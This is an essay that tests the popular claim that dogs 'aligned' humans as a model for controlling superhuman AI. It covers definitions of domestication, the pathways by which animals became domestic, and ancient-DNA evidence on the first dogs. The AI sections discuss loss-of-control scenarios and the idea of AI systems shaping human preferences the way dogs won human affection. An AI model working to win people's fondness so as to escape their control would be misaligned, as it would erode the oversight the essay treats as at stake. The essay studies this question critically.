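# Did dogs align humans? What domestication shows about weaker parties shaping stronger ones

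## The claim that dogs aligned humans

The domestic dog descends from an ancient population of grey wolves and lived alongside people before any other domestic animal did. Many people today feed dogs, house them, pay for their surgery and mourn them when they die, although dogs are less intelligent than people and have little power over them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) say that dogs "aligned" humans, using AI researchers' term for getting a capable system to act in someone else's interest. They suggest that if dogs managed this, people might manage it with AI more capable than themselves.

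The bluntest statement of the claim is in *I think I've solved the AI alignment problem* (2025), a half-joking blog post. It says that dogs domesticated humans some 14,000 years ago and then trained them until the humans were "better aligned". A chatbot wrote nearly all the rest of the post, so it illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. A more cheerful version went viral on social media, and Deng Siyuan quoted it in Chinese in the Huxiu essay *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), whose title asks whether AI domesticating people is the next episode of people domesticating dogs. According to the viral post, dogs came across their own equivalent of superintelligent AI 20,000 years ago, and now live among marvels they cannot understand, cared for by beings whose thoughts they cannot follow. The post judges that this has worked out rather well for dogs, since there are about a billion of them,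 most are fairly happy, and hardly any have to work.

The idea that dogs initiated domestication is older than the current interest in AI, and some scientists support it. In *We Didn't Domesticate Dogs. They Domesticated Us* (2013), Brian Hare and Vanessa Woods, two dog researchers at Duke University, argued that wolves approached people, probably to scavenge at dumps on the edge of settlements, and that it is more accurate to say the wolves adopted us.

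AI researchers have a particular reason to find this claim attractive, because there are few precedents for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of this, as Fortune (2025) reported. For *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer had to invent a case, so he wrote a series of imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He declined to explain how the ants made this happen, since real ants could not. Dogs would be a second real case, since we look after them even though they belong to another species and have no parental tie to us.

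### Alignment, shaping and selection

Testing the claim requires defining a few terms first. An agent is aligned with another party if its goals lead it to act in that party's interest, including when it loses something by doing so. This last condition matters because an agent may also help another party only for its own benefit. For example, a shopkeeper who is pleasant to a paying customer may or may not be aligned with the customer, and nobody can tell until being pleasant loses the shopkeeper money.

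Conitzer adds two refinements that matter for dogs. For him, alignment with ants means doing what the ants would want by their own concepts, which can differ from what humans think is good for ants. He also counts favourable behaviour as alignment only if somebody's intervention produced it, not if the stronger party would have behaved that way by default.

Superhuman AI, which many authors call superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically all tasks, including planning and research. The fear is that humans will lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Misaligned systems make this more likely, according to the report, though experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

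Shaping is a broader idea than alignment. It covers any lasting change that one party causes in what another wants or does, intentionally or not. Mosquitoes have shaped human behaviour, since millions of people sleep under nets, but that does not make humans aligned with mosquitoes. The stronger party in a relationship is the one that could end it or set its terms alone. A large dog can injure its owner, but the owner is the stronger party because the owner decides where the dog lives, when it eats and whether it breeds.

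Much of the shaping happened through selection, in which some kinds of individuals regularly leave more offspring than others. In natural selection, the environment causes the difference. If calmer wolves eat more at a rubbish heap because they do not bolt at every noise, and so raise more pups, calmness spreads without people doing anything. Unconscious selection results from how people treat animals when they have no breeding aim. Hare and Woods describe a case in which people would have killed bold, aggressive wolves and tolerated bold, friendly ones. Artificial selection is deliberate breeding. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents only for tameness towards people. Huxiu recounts that within ten generations the tame foxes were wagging their tails like dogs.

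### Who plays the dog

In February 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published *The canine model of AGI* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Cowen asks what superintelligence is manipulating humans right now, and his answer is babies and dogs, and for some people cats. He writes that dogs "induced humans to be fond of them", and that humans responded with clothes, toys and advanced surgery. He considers the fit imperfect, because owners spend too much time and money on their dogs and the dogs scratch the sofa. But he thinks the two species' preferences have evolved to match somewhat better. People liked friendly dogs and helped them reproduce, while the nastier ones mostly died at human hands or stayed away from the children. Cooperating with humans increased the number of dogs, even though people neuter a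 great many of them.

Cowen then compares AI chatbots to the dogs. He argues that the bots that please people most will "reproduce", perhaps through recommendations to friends and marketing, and that people will grow fond of them and start buying things to please them. He responds to the worry that bots will be far cleverer than any Irish setter by saying that dogs are already brilliant at the relevant skill, getting humans to love them, and that really smart bots would learn from them. He closes by asking why a "Darwinian/Coasean equilibrium" should seem so implausible. The phrase refers to Darwin and the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how parties bargain to reach arrangements that leave both better off. Cowen is disputing the assumption that humans and advanced AI would have nothing to gain from each other.

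He never proposes that people play the dog's role. Anyone who cites the post to support the view that humans could win over a superhuman AI has swapped the roles. This is an easy mistake to make because writers use at least three different comparisons between dogs and AI and shift from one to another.

One version of the comparison makes people the dog and AI the human. The viral post about dogs and their superintelligence uses this version. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used it too when he said he could picture a time when we will be to robots "what dogs are to humans", a line that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* revived in August 2026. TechRadar treats the line as a warning, while the viral post presents the same relationship as comforting, so the comparison alone does not establish how people should feel about it.

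Cowen's comparison makes AI the dog that wins our affection. Human motives are the ones that move, and AI does the moving.

Another comparison treats AI as the animal and people as its breeders. Huxiu likens a raw language model to a wolf and its later training to selective breeding. In the usual form of that training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is hopeful about this process. It argues that a desire to dominate is typical of creatures that evolved by natural selection, whereas the selection acting on AI favours usefulness and submissiveness. Cowen's post partly fits this comparison too, since in his scenario people decide which bots spread.

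The comparison with dogs bears directly on controlling superhuman AI only if people are the dog, because a weaker party shapes a stronger one only in that case. If AI is the dog, the comparison describes how machines might gain influence over people, which could be pleasant but could also mean people lose control. Breeding is relevant while developers can choose which systems to keep or discard. It would help with superhuman AI only if the bred traits lasted after AI became stronger than its breeders, and dogs offer no example of that. Huxiu points out that the domesticator has so far always been more intelligent than the animal.

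### Five premises

To get from the history of dogs to some hope about superhuman AI, the argument needs five premises:

1. Dogs, not humans, drove the relationship.
2. Human motives changed as a result.
3. The change serves dogs' interests.
4. The change holds when care becomes costly.
5. People stand to superhuman AI as dogs stood to humans.

"Drove" in premise 1 can mean two things. One is that wolves approached humans first. Bones or genomes would support this if they showed wolves near human camps already changing before any sign of people feeding them or raising their pups. Evidence of hand-reared pups at the very start of the dog lineage would count against it. Simulations can show whether scavenging could have produced a separate population in the time available, but not whether it did. For example, National Geographic's *Maybe dogs didn't need us at all to domesticate themselves*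 describes how the researchers Capaldi, Elzinga and their colleagues modelled wolves scavenging human refuse over 15,000 simulated years, varying whether tamer wolves preferred tame mates and whether the supply of refuse grew.

"Drove" can also mean that the dogs' side determined which animals survived and bred. Hare and Woods's account fits poorly with their title in this sense, because in it people kill some animals and tolerate others. Someone could accept that wolves made the first move by coming to the rubbish heap and still hold that humans did most of the shaping from then on. If premise 1 fails, the argument could still hold, since dogs might have changed people later, however the relationship began. But dogs would be a much poorer example of a weaker party taking the initiative.

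Premise 2 requires a change in what people want. Hare and Woods write that the relationship affected humans as strongly as it affected dogs, but the effects they list are mostly practical: dogs bark at strangers, and moose hunters in alpine regions bring home 56 percent more prey with dogs than without. People could keep dogs for these benefits without feeling any differently about animals. Better evidence would be a heritable difference in how people respond to dogs, if it spread after dogs appeared, or a lasting cultural change that can be traced to keeping them. It would count against the premise if people with no history of dog-keeping responded just as warmly to puppies, and to other baby-faced animals too.

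Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised this possibility in his reply to Hinton, as The Decoder reported. LeCun said evolution gave humans and many other species parental instincts, and that as a side effect they protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. On that view, dogs would have changed what people do by triggering a motive they already had. By Conitzer's standard, this looks more like finding humans partly aligned by default than like aligning them. The difference is important for AI, because somebody would first have to put the motive into the machine. LeCun thinks developers should do that by hard-coding objectives such as empathy and subservience to humans.

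The usual evidence for premise 3 is the number of dogs, but this is weak evidence. Chickens outnumber dogs many times over, and few people would say that chickens have aligned humans. Better evidence would show that dogs in human care live longer and suffer less than they otherwise would, and that people respond to what dogs want. Harm from breeding, confinement or neglect would be evidence against the premise if enough dogs suffered it, and the count has to include dogs that nobody owns. Huxiu takes the harsher view that dogs were tools for most of their history and that people bred them into German shepherds and chihuahuas for human purposes. Whether neutering serves dogs' interests depends on how those interests are defined. It may well be good for a dog's health, but it is hard to see it as something people do because dogs want it.

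Premise 4 follows from the clause about cost in the definition of alignment. The rival explanation is conditional care, which lasts only while some further condition holds, such as usefulness, affection, low cost or legal protection. Records from famines, wars, epidemics and periods of sudden poverty would help distinguish the two. If people generally kept sharing food with dogs that were of no use to them, without a law or a neighbour making them do so, premise 4 would gain a good deal of support. It would lose support if people abandoned and killed more dogs as dogs became harder to keep. The test depends on how common each response was, because a few devoted owners prove little either way. Hare and Woods suggest that hunter-gatherers may have eaten dogs when food ran short, starting with the dogs that hunted worst.

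Horses show what can happen when care depends on usefulness. Huxiu reports that the United States had more than 26 million working horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after engines had taken over the work. Dogs might be safer than horses if people feed them out of affection as well as for their usefulness, though that care is still conditional because affection can lapse.

Premise 5 is about machines that nobody is known to have built, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. The dog and AI cases would have to be alike in whatever features let dogs shape humans. If those features were shared mammalian instincts, AI starts without them. Conitzer similarly notes, in discussing ants, that humans and ants both evolved, while AI is "of our own creation". That difference could also favour people, who, unlike wolves, can influence what the stronger party is like before it becomes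 stronger.

If mutual need aligned humans with dogs, then it matters whether AI needs people. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might be kind to people because they could not survive without them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes up this idea and concludes that dependence can favour behaviour that benefits humans, "but not automatically". This is more likely when AI lineages (successive generations of systems) face systematic risks of failure and people preferentially restore the aligned ones afterwards. Evidence that these conditions hold, and continue to hold as AI grows more capable, would support premise 5. Evidence against it would include alignment weakening once developers lift restrictions on how a system operates, or AI autonomous enough to keep expanding while the human population declined. Humans are already in a similar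 position towards dogs, since most people could get by without them. If people look after dogs anyway, a superhuman AI would have to share their reason for doing so.

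## What counts as domestication

Biologists and archaeologists do not agree on what domestication means. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected several dozen definitions in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. The definitions differ over whether domestication requires human control, benefit to humans, deliberate breeding or even ownership. Three recent ones show how much the answer to "who domesticated whom?" depends on the definition used.

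The archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes domestication in *Core questions in domestication research* (2015) as a "coevolutionary mutualism between domesticator and domesticate". In a mutualism both species gain, though not necessarily equally, and in coevolution each changes in response to the other. Biologists measure this gain by fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves. Zeder treats management and agriculture as related but separate processes.

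Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, narrows domestication to a specialised kind of mutualism, where one partner "controls the fitness of another in order to gain resources" or services. This purpose need not be conscious. He objects to definitions centred on human intention because they play down unconscious selection and leave out farming insects.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, drop both control and mutual benefit as criteria. They define domestication as "evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche", meaning living conditions that human activity creates, such as a rubbish dump or a grain store. A population is domestic once it cannot sustain itself outside such a niche. Members living elsewhere die faster than they breed, so their numbers hold up only if newcomers keep arriving. Lord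 and colleagues place populations on a scale with five categories, and members of the dog family occupy four of them. Some wolves in northern Canada thrive where there is almost no human disturbance, coyotes tolerate some disturbance, red foxes exploit it but could manage without it, and dogs need it. The other category, between the wolves and the coyotes, holds populations that mostly avoid people, such as some African wildcats.

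"Dogs domesticated humans" is false by Purugganan's definition. Dogs get food and shelter from people but do not control human reproduction, while people control the reproduction of many dogs. Purugganan also questions whether humans are domesticated. The claim has no meaning under Lord and colleagues' definition, because only a nonhuman population can be domestic. Zeder's definition fits the claim best because it requires both sides to change, and someone could fairly use it to say that dogs and people changed each other. But it still distinguishes a domesticator from a domesticated party, and the fact that both gained does not establish which was the domesticator.

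Some researchers would rather not use the verb "domesticate". Spengler and colleagues recommend writing that wheat evolved traits of domestication, and count "ancient people domesticated wheat" as incorrect usage. Brookshire (2025) reported in *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* that Lord and her co-author Elinor Karlsson say "domestic" and avoid "domesticated", which suggests that humans did something on purpose. On this usage, we would say neither that humans domesticated dogs nor that dogs domesticated humans.

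### Six hard cases

The definitions give different results for animals that most people would classify without hesitation. Lord and colleagues themselves classified the dogs, cats, horses and bedbugs. The classifications in the other two columns mostly come from applying the definitions' wording.

| Case | Coevolutionary mutualism | Control of another species' fitness | Dependence on a human-made niche |
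|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dogs | Yes, if owners gain too | Yes | Yes, as part of the wider dog population |
| Free-ranging dogs | Unclear, since people may gain little | Doubtful, since nobody controls their breeding | Yes |
| Cats | Probably, since they caught mice | Pedigree cats yes, others doubtful | Yes in Eurasia, not in parts of Australia |
| Horses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bedbugs | No | No | Probably yes |
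| Fungi that leafcutter ants farm | Yes | Yes | No, since neither partner is human |

For the argument about alignment, the choice of definition matters most with dogs. Lord and colleagues give an estimate that between 76 and 83 percent of all dogs live outside direct human control, so a definition that depends on control fits most dogs badly. Their own definition applies to self-sustaining populations, but many pedigree dogs do not belong to one. Breeders have given some dogs such deformed skeletons that they rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. The supplement, *Evolving around humans*, avoids this problem by giving a captive group the status of the population it came from, so poodles count as domestic because dogs do.

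House cats in Eurasia seem to need people. In a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, camera traps running over 4,000 nights recorded cats only at farms still in use. In Australia, where cats have no natural competitors, they sustain themselves even in the Gibson Desert. Horses can also maintain their populations without people, so Lord and colleagues class them with the red foxes as exploiters. Bedbugs count as domesticated because all of them, even those that feed on bats, live only in human structures.

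Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, pointed out that under this definition a population can become domestic without evolving. If people cut down old forests, birds that nest in tree holes may come to depend on nest boxes, although the birds themselves haven't changed. This is a serious objection to a definition that calls domestication an evolutionary process. Kohl prefers a version of the classical view, in which a population provides people with some service or resource and evolves to provide more of it. With the roles reversed, this definition makes "dogs domesticated humans" a testable claim that humans evolved to provide dogs with more care.

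In a 2026 comment on both proposals from the previous year, Kosovsky, Glazko and Glazko argued that domestication was too consequential "to be treated primarily as a matter of formal definition", and that the definition from Spengler and colleagues failed to distinguish domesticated species from those that merely live around people. That definition covers any heritable change in a population's traits caused by interactions with humans, so it includes garden weeds and birds at a feeder. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, answered that a term without a formal definition is unscientific, but conceded that the second criticism was "largely correct".

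Spengler and Oliveira then spent most of their reply on Lord and colleagues, whose scheme they found too complicated to catch on. Their best example comes from upstate New York, where Spengler as a boy often saw cats deep in the forest. Conservation has since brought coyotes back, and a cat there would now be a rare sight. Under the 2025 definition, protecting coyotes would have helped to make the cats domestic. Other parts of the reply misread Lord and colleagues. Spengler and Oliveira write as if Lord and colleagues thought domestication was a mutualism, but Lord and colleagues argue at some length that it need not be. The reply also says the definition includes bedbugs but not body lice, when it includes both and excludes head lice.

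None of the three definitions is much help in deciding who shaped whom. One concerns whether both sides gain, another whether one side controls the other's breeding, and the third whether one side could survive alone. Gain, control and dependence do not always occur together in dogs. A village dog that lives on scraps depends heavily on people, but nobody controls its breeding, and it may bring them very little. It is more informative to ask about each separately than to ask which party is the domesticator.

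### Habituated, tame and domestic

Much of the popular case for dogs also conflates three conditions that can occur separately. A habituated animal no longer flees from people. A tame animal seeks people out because it has a social bond with them. A domestic animal belongs to a population that evolved alongside people, however that individual responds to them. Bighorn sheep that get used to hikers are habituated. A hand-raised wolf may be tame, but its pups will not inherit that tameness. A street dog that has never had a friendly encounter with a person is domestic but not tame.

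Spengler and colleagues distinguish domestication from taming by heredity. They describe taming as a change in an animal's stress hormones that comes from being near humans and is not passed on. When the change becomes heritable, they call it domestication. Belyaev's foxes, which he bred for tameness, meet that definition. Farmed foxes still fail the stricter test of Lord and colleagues, because those that escape from fur farms can thrive in the wild. The question of what to call Belyaev's foxes led Lord and Karlsson to work on a definition, according to Brookshire.

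The same distinction applies to humans. A puppy that wins over a reluctant father has done something like taming him, but the effect may go no further than that household, which would not be enough to support Premise 2.

### Three routes into human company

Only some species began the process of domestication themselves. *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (Zeder 2012) describes three routes, and *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller 2014) traces about thirty species along them.

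Cats took the commensal pathway, which starts with animals living off what people leave around. People who were beginning to cultivate cereals stored grain, which attracted mice, and the mice attracted wildcats. Calmer wildcats then became more common, as calmer wolves would at a rubbish heap. The cats got used to people, then lived partly off the settlement, and eventually people benefited from them too. Only then could people start confining them and choosing which ones bred. By about 11,000 years ago, people had taken cats by sea to Cyprus. Larson and Fuller treat the dog as the standard example of this pathway, though supporters of the adoption account disagree.

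Goats took the prey pathway. They were wary of people and would never have come for scraps, so humans began the process by hunting them. When game became scarce, hunters in the Fertile Crescent changed which animals they killed, and by about 10,000 years ago they were taking mainly young males and letting the females live to produce more offspring. They went from managing wild game to managing herds, and then to controlling what the animals ate and which ones bred. Docile animals did better at every stage. All this could have happened without anyone intending to domesticate goats, since people could have been trying throughout to maintain their supply of meat.

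People domesticated horses through the directed pathway, the only one that begins with a deliberate plan. They already kept livestock, so they could imagine a domestic version of a wild animal. They had sometimes hunted horses before, but they brought them under control for transport, then selected for tameness and other traits over many generations. Most domestic animals today were domesticated this way within the past few hundred years, including the hamster, whose entire global population descends from two siblings taken from the Syrian Desert in 1930.

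Larson and Fuller conclude that the earliest domestic animals cannot have been the result of a plan. This supports the claim that dogs aligned humans less than it might seem to, because it rules out a human plan without showing that wolves had one. On the commensal pathway, animals do come to people, but for food that people made available without thinking about them. The way a species was first domesticated also doesn't determine who controls it later. Donkeys were domesticated by the directed pathway, yet African donkey owners do little to manage their breeding (*A workflow to design new directed domestication programs*, 2021).

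### Did wheat domesticate people?

The view that dogs took charge of the relationship has precedents in scholarship. In a 2012 chapter, Zeder divides earlier writers into those who saw domestication as human mastery, those who saw it as mutualism, and those who held that plants and animals manipulated unwitting humans at a cost to human fitness. Zeder puts David Rindos in the last group, along with Darcy Morey, who wrote about early dogs, and Stephen Budiansky, whose 1992 book is subtitled *Why Animals Chose Domestication*. Rindos asked whether the human domesticated the grass or the grass the human, and answered that one could equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". Michael Pollan and Yuval Noah Harari later popularized the question, which many people now know as the saying that wheat domesticated us.

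Some solid facts support the saying. Wheat was once a wild grass, and people have since cleared, ploughed and watered an enormous area of land for it. Spengler and colleagues even say that maize, wheat and soya beans "have manipulated humans" into changing nearly every ecosystem on Earth. Farming also harmed people's health. Lord and colleagues list worse teeth, shortages of vitamins and minerals, and new diseases from livestock, probably including measles.

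There is much less evidence that crops changed human biology, and wheat mostly changed how people spend their days. Spengler and colleagues report that critics have challenged or disproved the main examples of human genes evolving in response to farming. One of the few examples they still accept is that some farming populations produce more amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. Even this is disputed, because research that Lord and colleagues cite dates the selection for extra amylase genes to hundreds of thousands of years before agriculture.

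That is still shaping in the broad sense. But a wheat plant has no mind, so it cannot want anything from a farmer, notice whether it got what it wanted, or try something else if it didn't. The farmer can do all of these things, and can sow barley next year. If wheat shaped people, one party can shape another without any aim or control over the result, and words such as "chose" and "manipulated" wrongly imply intention. This loose sense of "domesticate" also covers far more than its users probably want. Spengler and colleagues ask whether flowering plants domesticated the insects that pollinate them, and whether acacias domesticated the ants that live in their thorns.

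One species can influence another without intending to, because selection can produce the effect. Some weeds have come to look so much like the crop around them that farmers fail to pull them up. For generations, people removed the plants that stood out and missed the ones that did not, until the remaining weeds could fool even an attentive farmer. Some of these mimics became crops themselves. A plant with no mind had evolved to exploit the way a much more intelligent species sees. Dogs could have acquired an appealing face or manner in the same way, if people fed the appealing ones and drove off the rest. Unlike wheat, a dog begging at the table wants the sausage and notices when begging works, but it is not trying to change how people will feel about dogs in the future.

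I think this reply refutes the claim that a weaker and less intelligent party can have no real effect on a stronger one.

This kind of selection is less useful to people who want to use dogs as a model, because it needs many generations and many failures. The failures here were weeds on the compost heap and wolves that people killed or chased away. Such selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not those descendants live well.

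Domestication also doesn't give the weaker party a way to hold the stronger one to the original terms. Chickens descend from red junglefowl that came to the fields when people in Asia took up dry rice farming. According to Lord and colleagues, more than 500 years went by before chickens became part of the human diet. Today people raise nearly all of them to be eaten.

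## What ancient DNA and bones show about the first dogs

The claim that dogs drove the relationship concerns the period when some wolves were becoming dogs, and nobody has yet found remains of an animal that clearly belonged to that transition. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports published estimates of its date ranging from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago. (The Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, ended with the last Ice Age, about 11,700 years ago.) Genetic dating has wide margins of error, and for a long time researchers had to identify early dogs by the shape of their bones, although the first dogs may have looked just like wolves.

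In March 2026, *Nature* published two papers that identified Palaeolithic dogs from their nuclear DNA, which an animal inherits from both parents. Until then, the oldest dogs confirmed this way were about 10,900 years old. The oldest is now 15,800 years old.

### Telling a dog from a wolf

Dogs tend to have smaller, shorter skulls and wider palates than wolves. But the ranges overlap and the oldest remains are often fragments, so it is easy to mistake a small or short-faced wolf for a dog.

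Bone chemistry also helps show what the animal ate. Nitrogen has a light and a heavy form, or isotope, and the heavy form builds up at each step of a food chain. In bone protein, the amino acid phenylalanine keeps roughly the proportion of heavy nitrogen it had in the plants or algae at the bottom of the chain, while the proportion in glutamic acid rises with every step. The gap between the two gives the animal's position in the food chain. A dog that shares people's meals should have isotope values similar to theirs, but so might a wolf that hunts the same prey as people, and Marsh and colleagues accept that isotopes cannot show whether an animal was wild or domestic.

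Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to offspring, so it traces just one of an animal's many lines of descent. Each cell holds many copies, so some of it often survives in old bones when little other DNA does. Dogs fall into five mitochondrial branches, and the closest relatives of each branch are wolves. Several suspected Palaeolithic dogs fell just outside one of these branches, closer to dogs than to most wolves, which left it unclear whether they were dogs.

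Nuclear DNA gives a much firmer answer because it combines thousands of lines of descent. The test relies on genetic drift, the random change in the frequency of genetic variants over generations. All known dogs share a stretch of ancestry in which drift made some variants more common and others rarer, so a new bone from the same lineage should carry the same pattern. Geneticists measure this with a statistic called outgroup *f*₃, which is the average of (*w* − *x*)(*w* − *b*) over all positions in the genome, where *w* is the frequency of a variant in a reference wolf, *x* its frequency in the unknown animal and *b* its frequency in a known dog.

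Suppose a variant is at a frequency of 0.5 in wolves but drifted to 0.8 in the ancestors of all dogs. If the unknown animal is a dog, both differences are −0.3 and their product is +0.09. If the two animals' ancestors had drifted separately, one frequency would often have risen where the other fell, and the products would largely cancel out. Wolves still score above zero because the reference wolf has drifted too, but dogs score clearly higher.

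Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, used this test on 216 bones and teeth, at least 181 of them from Europe before farming. Their known dog was a present-day Basenji, an African breed. Most of the DNA in an old bone comes from microbes, and this was the main obstacle. In 79 percent of the pre-farming remains, less than 1 percent of the DNA belonged to the animal itself. The researchers made short synthetic strands that bind to 486,547 chosen positions in the dog genome and used them to extract the matching fragments. This generally increased the animal's share of the DNA by a factor of 10 to 100. About 500 readable positions were enough to tell a dog from a wolf, and 141 of the 216 remains had at least that many.

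In this test, "dog" means a member of the lineage that includes all known dogs. Bergström and colleagues note that if people had domesticated other wolves whose descendants died out, the test would classify those animals as wolves.

### The early dogs that were wolves

Between 2002 and 2012, archaeologists identified several Ice Age animals as dogs. A skull from Goyet cave in Belgium was about 34,000 years old, one from Razboinichya Cave in the Altai Mountains about 33,000, and remains from Předmostí in Czechia about 28,500. If these were dogs, the relationship between dogs and people began long before the coldest part of the Ice Age. *Genome Sequencing Highlights the Dynamic Early History of Dogs* (2014) left open whether such animals were ancestors of living dogs, products of failed attempts at domestication or unusual wolves.

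The argument was at first about how to measure a skull. Drake, Coquerelle and Colombeau (2015), in *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls contradicts the suggested domestication*, compared whole skull shapes in three dimensions instead of measuring distances with calipers. They concluded that the Goyet skull and a younger one from Eliseevichi in western Russia belonged to wolves. Galeta (2020), in *Morphological evidence for early dog domestication in the European Pleistocene*, defended the older view that the disputed skulls came from dogs, arguing that they were shorter than those of wolves from the same regions and had a wider palate and braincase.

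Marsh and colleagues have since reported, based on nuclear DNA, that the animals from Goyet, Předmostí, Razboinichya and Eliseevichi all belonged to wolf populations that are now extinct. That rules them out as early members of the dog lineage, though some could have been tame, since hand-raising a wolf does not change its genome.

Clues other than DNA can make a wolf seem like a dog. A smaller animal from Goyet lived 13,700 years ago, when dogs certainly existed. Its size suggested that it was a dog, as did its red-stained bones, which people had worked. But Bergström and colleagues found that its ancestry was entirely that of a wolf.

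Bergström and colleagues found dog DNA in eight remains from Goyet, Předmostí and the German cave of Gnirshöhle, all sites with Palaeolithic tools, but rejected all eight as evidence of Palaeolithic dogs. One of the Goyet dogs was only 2,300 years old and one from Předmostí 2,900, so their bones must have got into the older deposits later. The Gnirshöhle bones were about 15,400 years old, but the dog DNA in them had too little of the chemical damage that builds up with age and was suspiciously similar to that of the Bernese Mountain Dog. Most likely, the bones came from wolves and were contaminated with modern dog DNA.

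### The oldest confirmed dogs

Marsh and colleagues sampled 27 bones and teeth from six sites and recovered nuclear DNA from eight animals, six of them dogs. Two of the dogs are Palaeolithic. One, from Pınarbaşı on the central plateau of Türkiye, lived about 15,800 years ago. The other, from Gough's Cave in Somerset, England, lived about 14,300 years ago. A wolf of about the same age lay in the same deposit.

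The two dogs also helped identify others. Both belonged to the mitochondrial branch that had been hard to place, which Marsh and colleagues now call C5. Suspected dogs from Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany (where people had apparently nursed a sick puppy), Kesslerloch in Switzerland and Grotta Paglicci in Italy also belong to it. The animals in this branch with readable nuclear genomes are dogs, so the rest probably are too.

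Bergström and colleagues confirmed this for Kesslerloch. They took 104 samples from the site, and of those they could identify, 62 came from wolves and one from a dog. Some of the samples may come from the same animal, so the number of wolves is unknown. The dog sample came from a specimen that archaeologists had already proposed was a dog, based on its shape.

| Find | Approximate age in years | Identification | Basis |
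|---|---|---|---|
| Goyet, Belgium (skull) | 34,000 | Wolf | Nuclear DNA |
| Razboinichya, Russia | 33,000 | Wolf | Nuclear DNA |
| Předmostí, Czechia | 28,500 | Wolf | Nuclear DNA |
| Eliseevichi, Russia | 17,600 | Wolf | Nuclear DNA |
| Pınarbaşı, Türkiye | 15,800 | Dog | Nuclear DNA |
| Gough's Cave, England | 14,300 | Dog | Nuclear DNA |
| Bonn-Oberkassel, Germany | 14,300 | Probably dog | Mitochondrial DNA, shape and burial |
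| Kesslerloch, Switzerland | 14,200 | Dog | Nuclear DNA |
| Grotta Paglicci, Italy | 14,100 | Probably dog | Mitochondrial DNA |
| Goyet, Belgium (small animal) | 13,700 | Wolf | Nuclear DNA |

Recognisable dog skulls appear in large studies only several thousand years later. Evin et al. (2025), in *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology*, made three-dimensional models of 643 skulls from the past 50,000 years and measured how far each departed from the average modern wolf. The team used the 151 skulls that differed significantly from that average as its standard for the domestic shape (Current Archaeology, *Science Notes*, 2026). By this standard, 281 of the archaeological skulls belonged to dogs, and every Ice Age skull was shaped like a wolf's. The oldest dog skull, from Veretye in north-western Russia, was about 11,000 years old.

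So the lineage existed for at least 4,800 years before the earliest skull that this method can recognise as a dog's. The scarcity of complete Ice Age skulls may explain part of the gap. But the gap also fits with dogs having lived among people for a long time before their heads changed much. In that case, relying on skull shape would mean missing some real dogs, as well as mistaking other animals for dogs.

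Dogs' skulls diversified quickly once they began to change. They had become smaller by some time between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago, and more varied in shape from about 8,200 years ago. The 43 earliest dogs in the study, from before and just after the spread of farming, already had about half the range of skull shapes found today, although there were no bulldogs or borzois yet. Evin et al. attribute the early variety to selection by humans and to changes in climate and food. Their measurements cannot separate these causes or show whether people bred dogs on purpose.

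### Life beside people

At Pınarbaşı, people buried newborn and young dogs in the same part of the site as their own dead. At Gough's Cave, Ice Age hunter-gatherers of the Magdalenian culture shaped human skulls into cups and engraved human bones, which archaeologists interpret as part of a funeral practice that included cannibalism. The Magdalenians altered dog bones after death in similar ways, and one dog's jaw has a human-made hole where the chewing muscle attaches. Marsh and colleagues interpret the treatment of the dogs at both sites as symbolic.

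These dogs probably mattered to people, but it is harder to judge whether people were fond of them. A burial among human graves suggests some attachment, but at Gough's Cave, where people ate their dead, being treated like a person meant something different. Neither practice shows how people treated the dogs while they were alive.

The diets are a little more informative about that. The Pınarbaşı puppies died around birth, so their bones mostly reflect what their mothers ate. The mothers' diet differed from the people's but seems to have included food from the water. The layers left by people living at the site contain many bones of small freshwater fish, probably caught with nets. Marsh and colleagues infer that people fed the dogs "directly or indirectly", which could include both giving them fish and leaving scraps that they scavenged. At Gough's Cave, the dogs, the people and the wolf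 all occupied about the same place in the food chain. The wolf may also have lived close to people, or all three may have eaten the same wild animals.

The best evidence that people valued dogs is how far the animals travelled. Gough's Cave and Pınarbaşı are about 3,000 kilometres apart, yet the two dogs were more similar to each other than to any other dog in the study. Their most recent common ancestor in the maternal line lived about 16,900 years ago (range roughly 18,600 to 15,900). The people at the two sites belonged to populations that had separated before then.

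To see how unusual this was, Marsh and colleagues compared dogs and humans from 35 sites dating from the late Ice Age to the Middle Ages. They measured the shared genetic drift between dogs at each pair of sites, then did the same for the people. People who were genetically similar tended to have similar dogs, with a correlation of about 0.40 after allowing for distance and age. Gough's Cave and Pınarbaşı were an exception, since their dogs were much more alike than their people.

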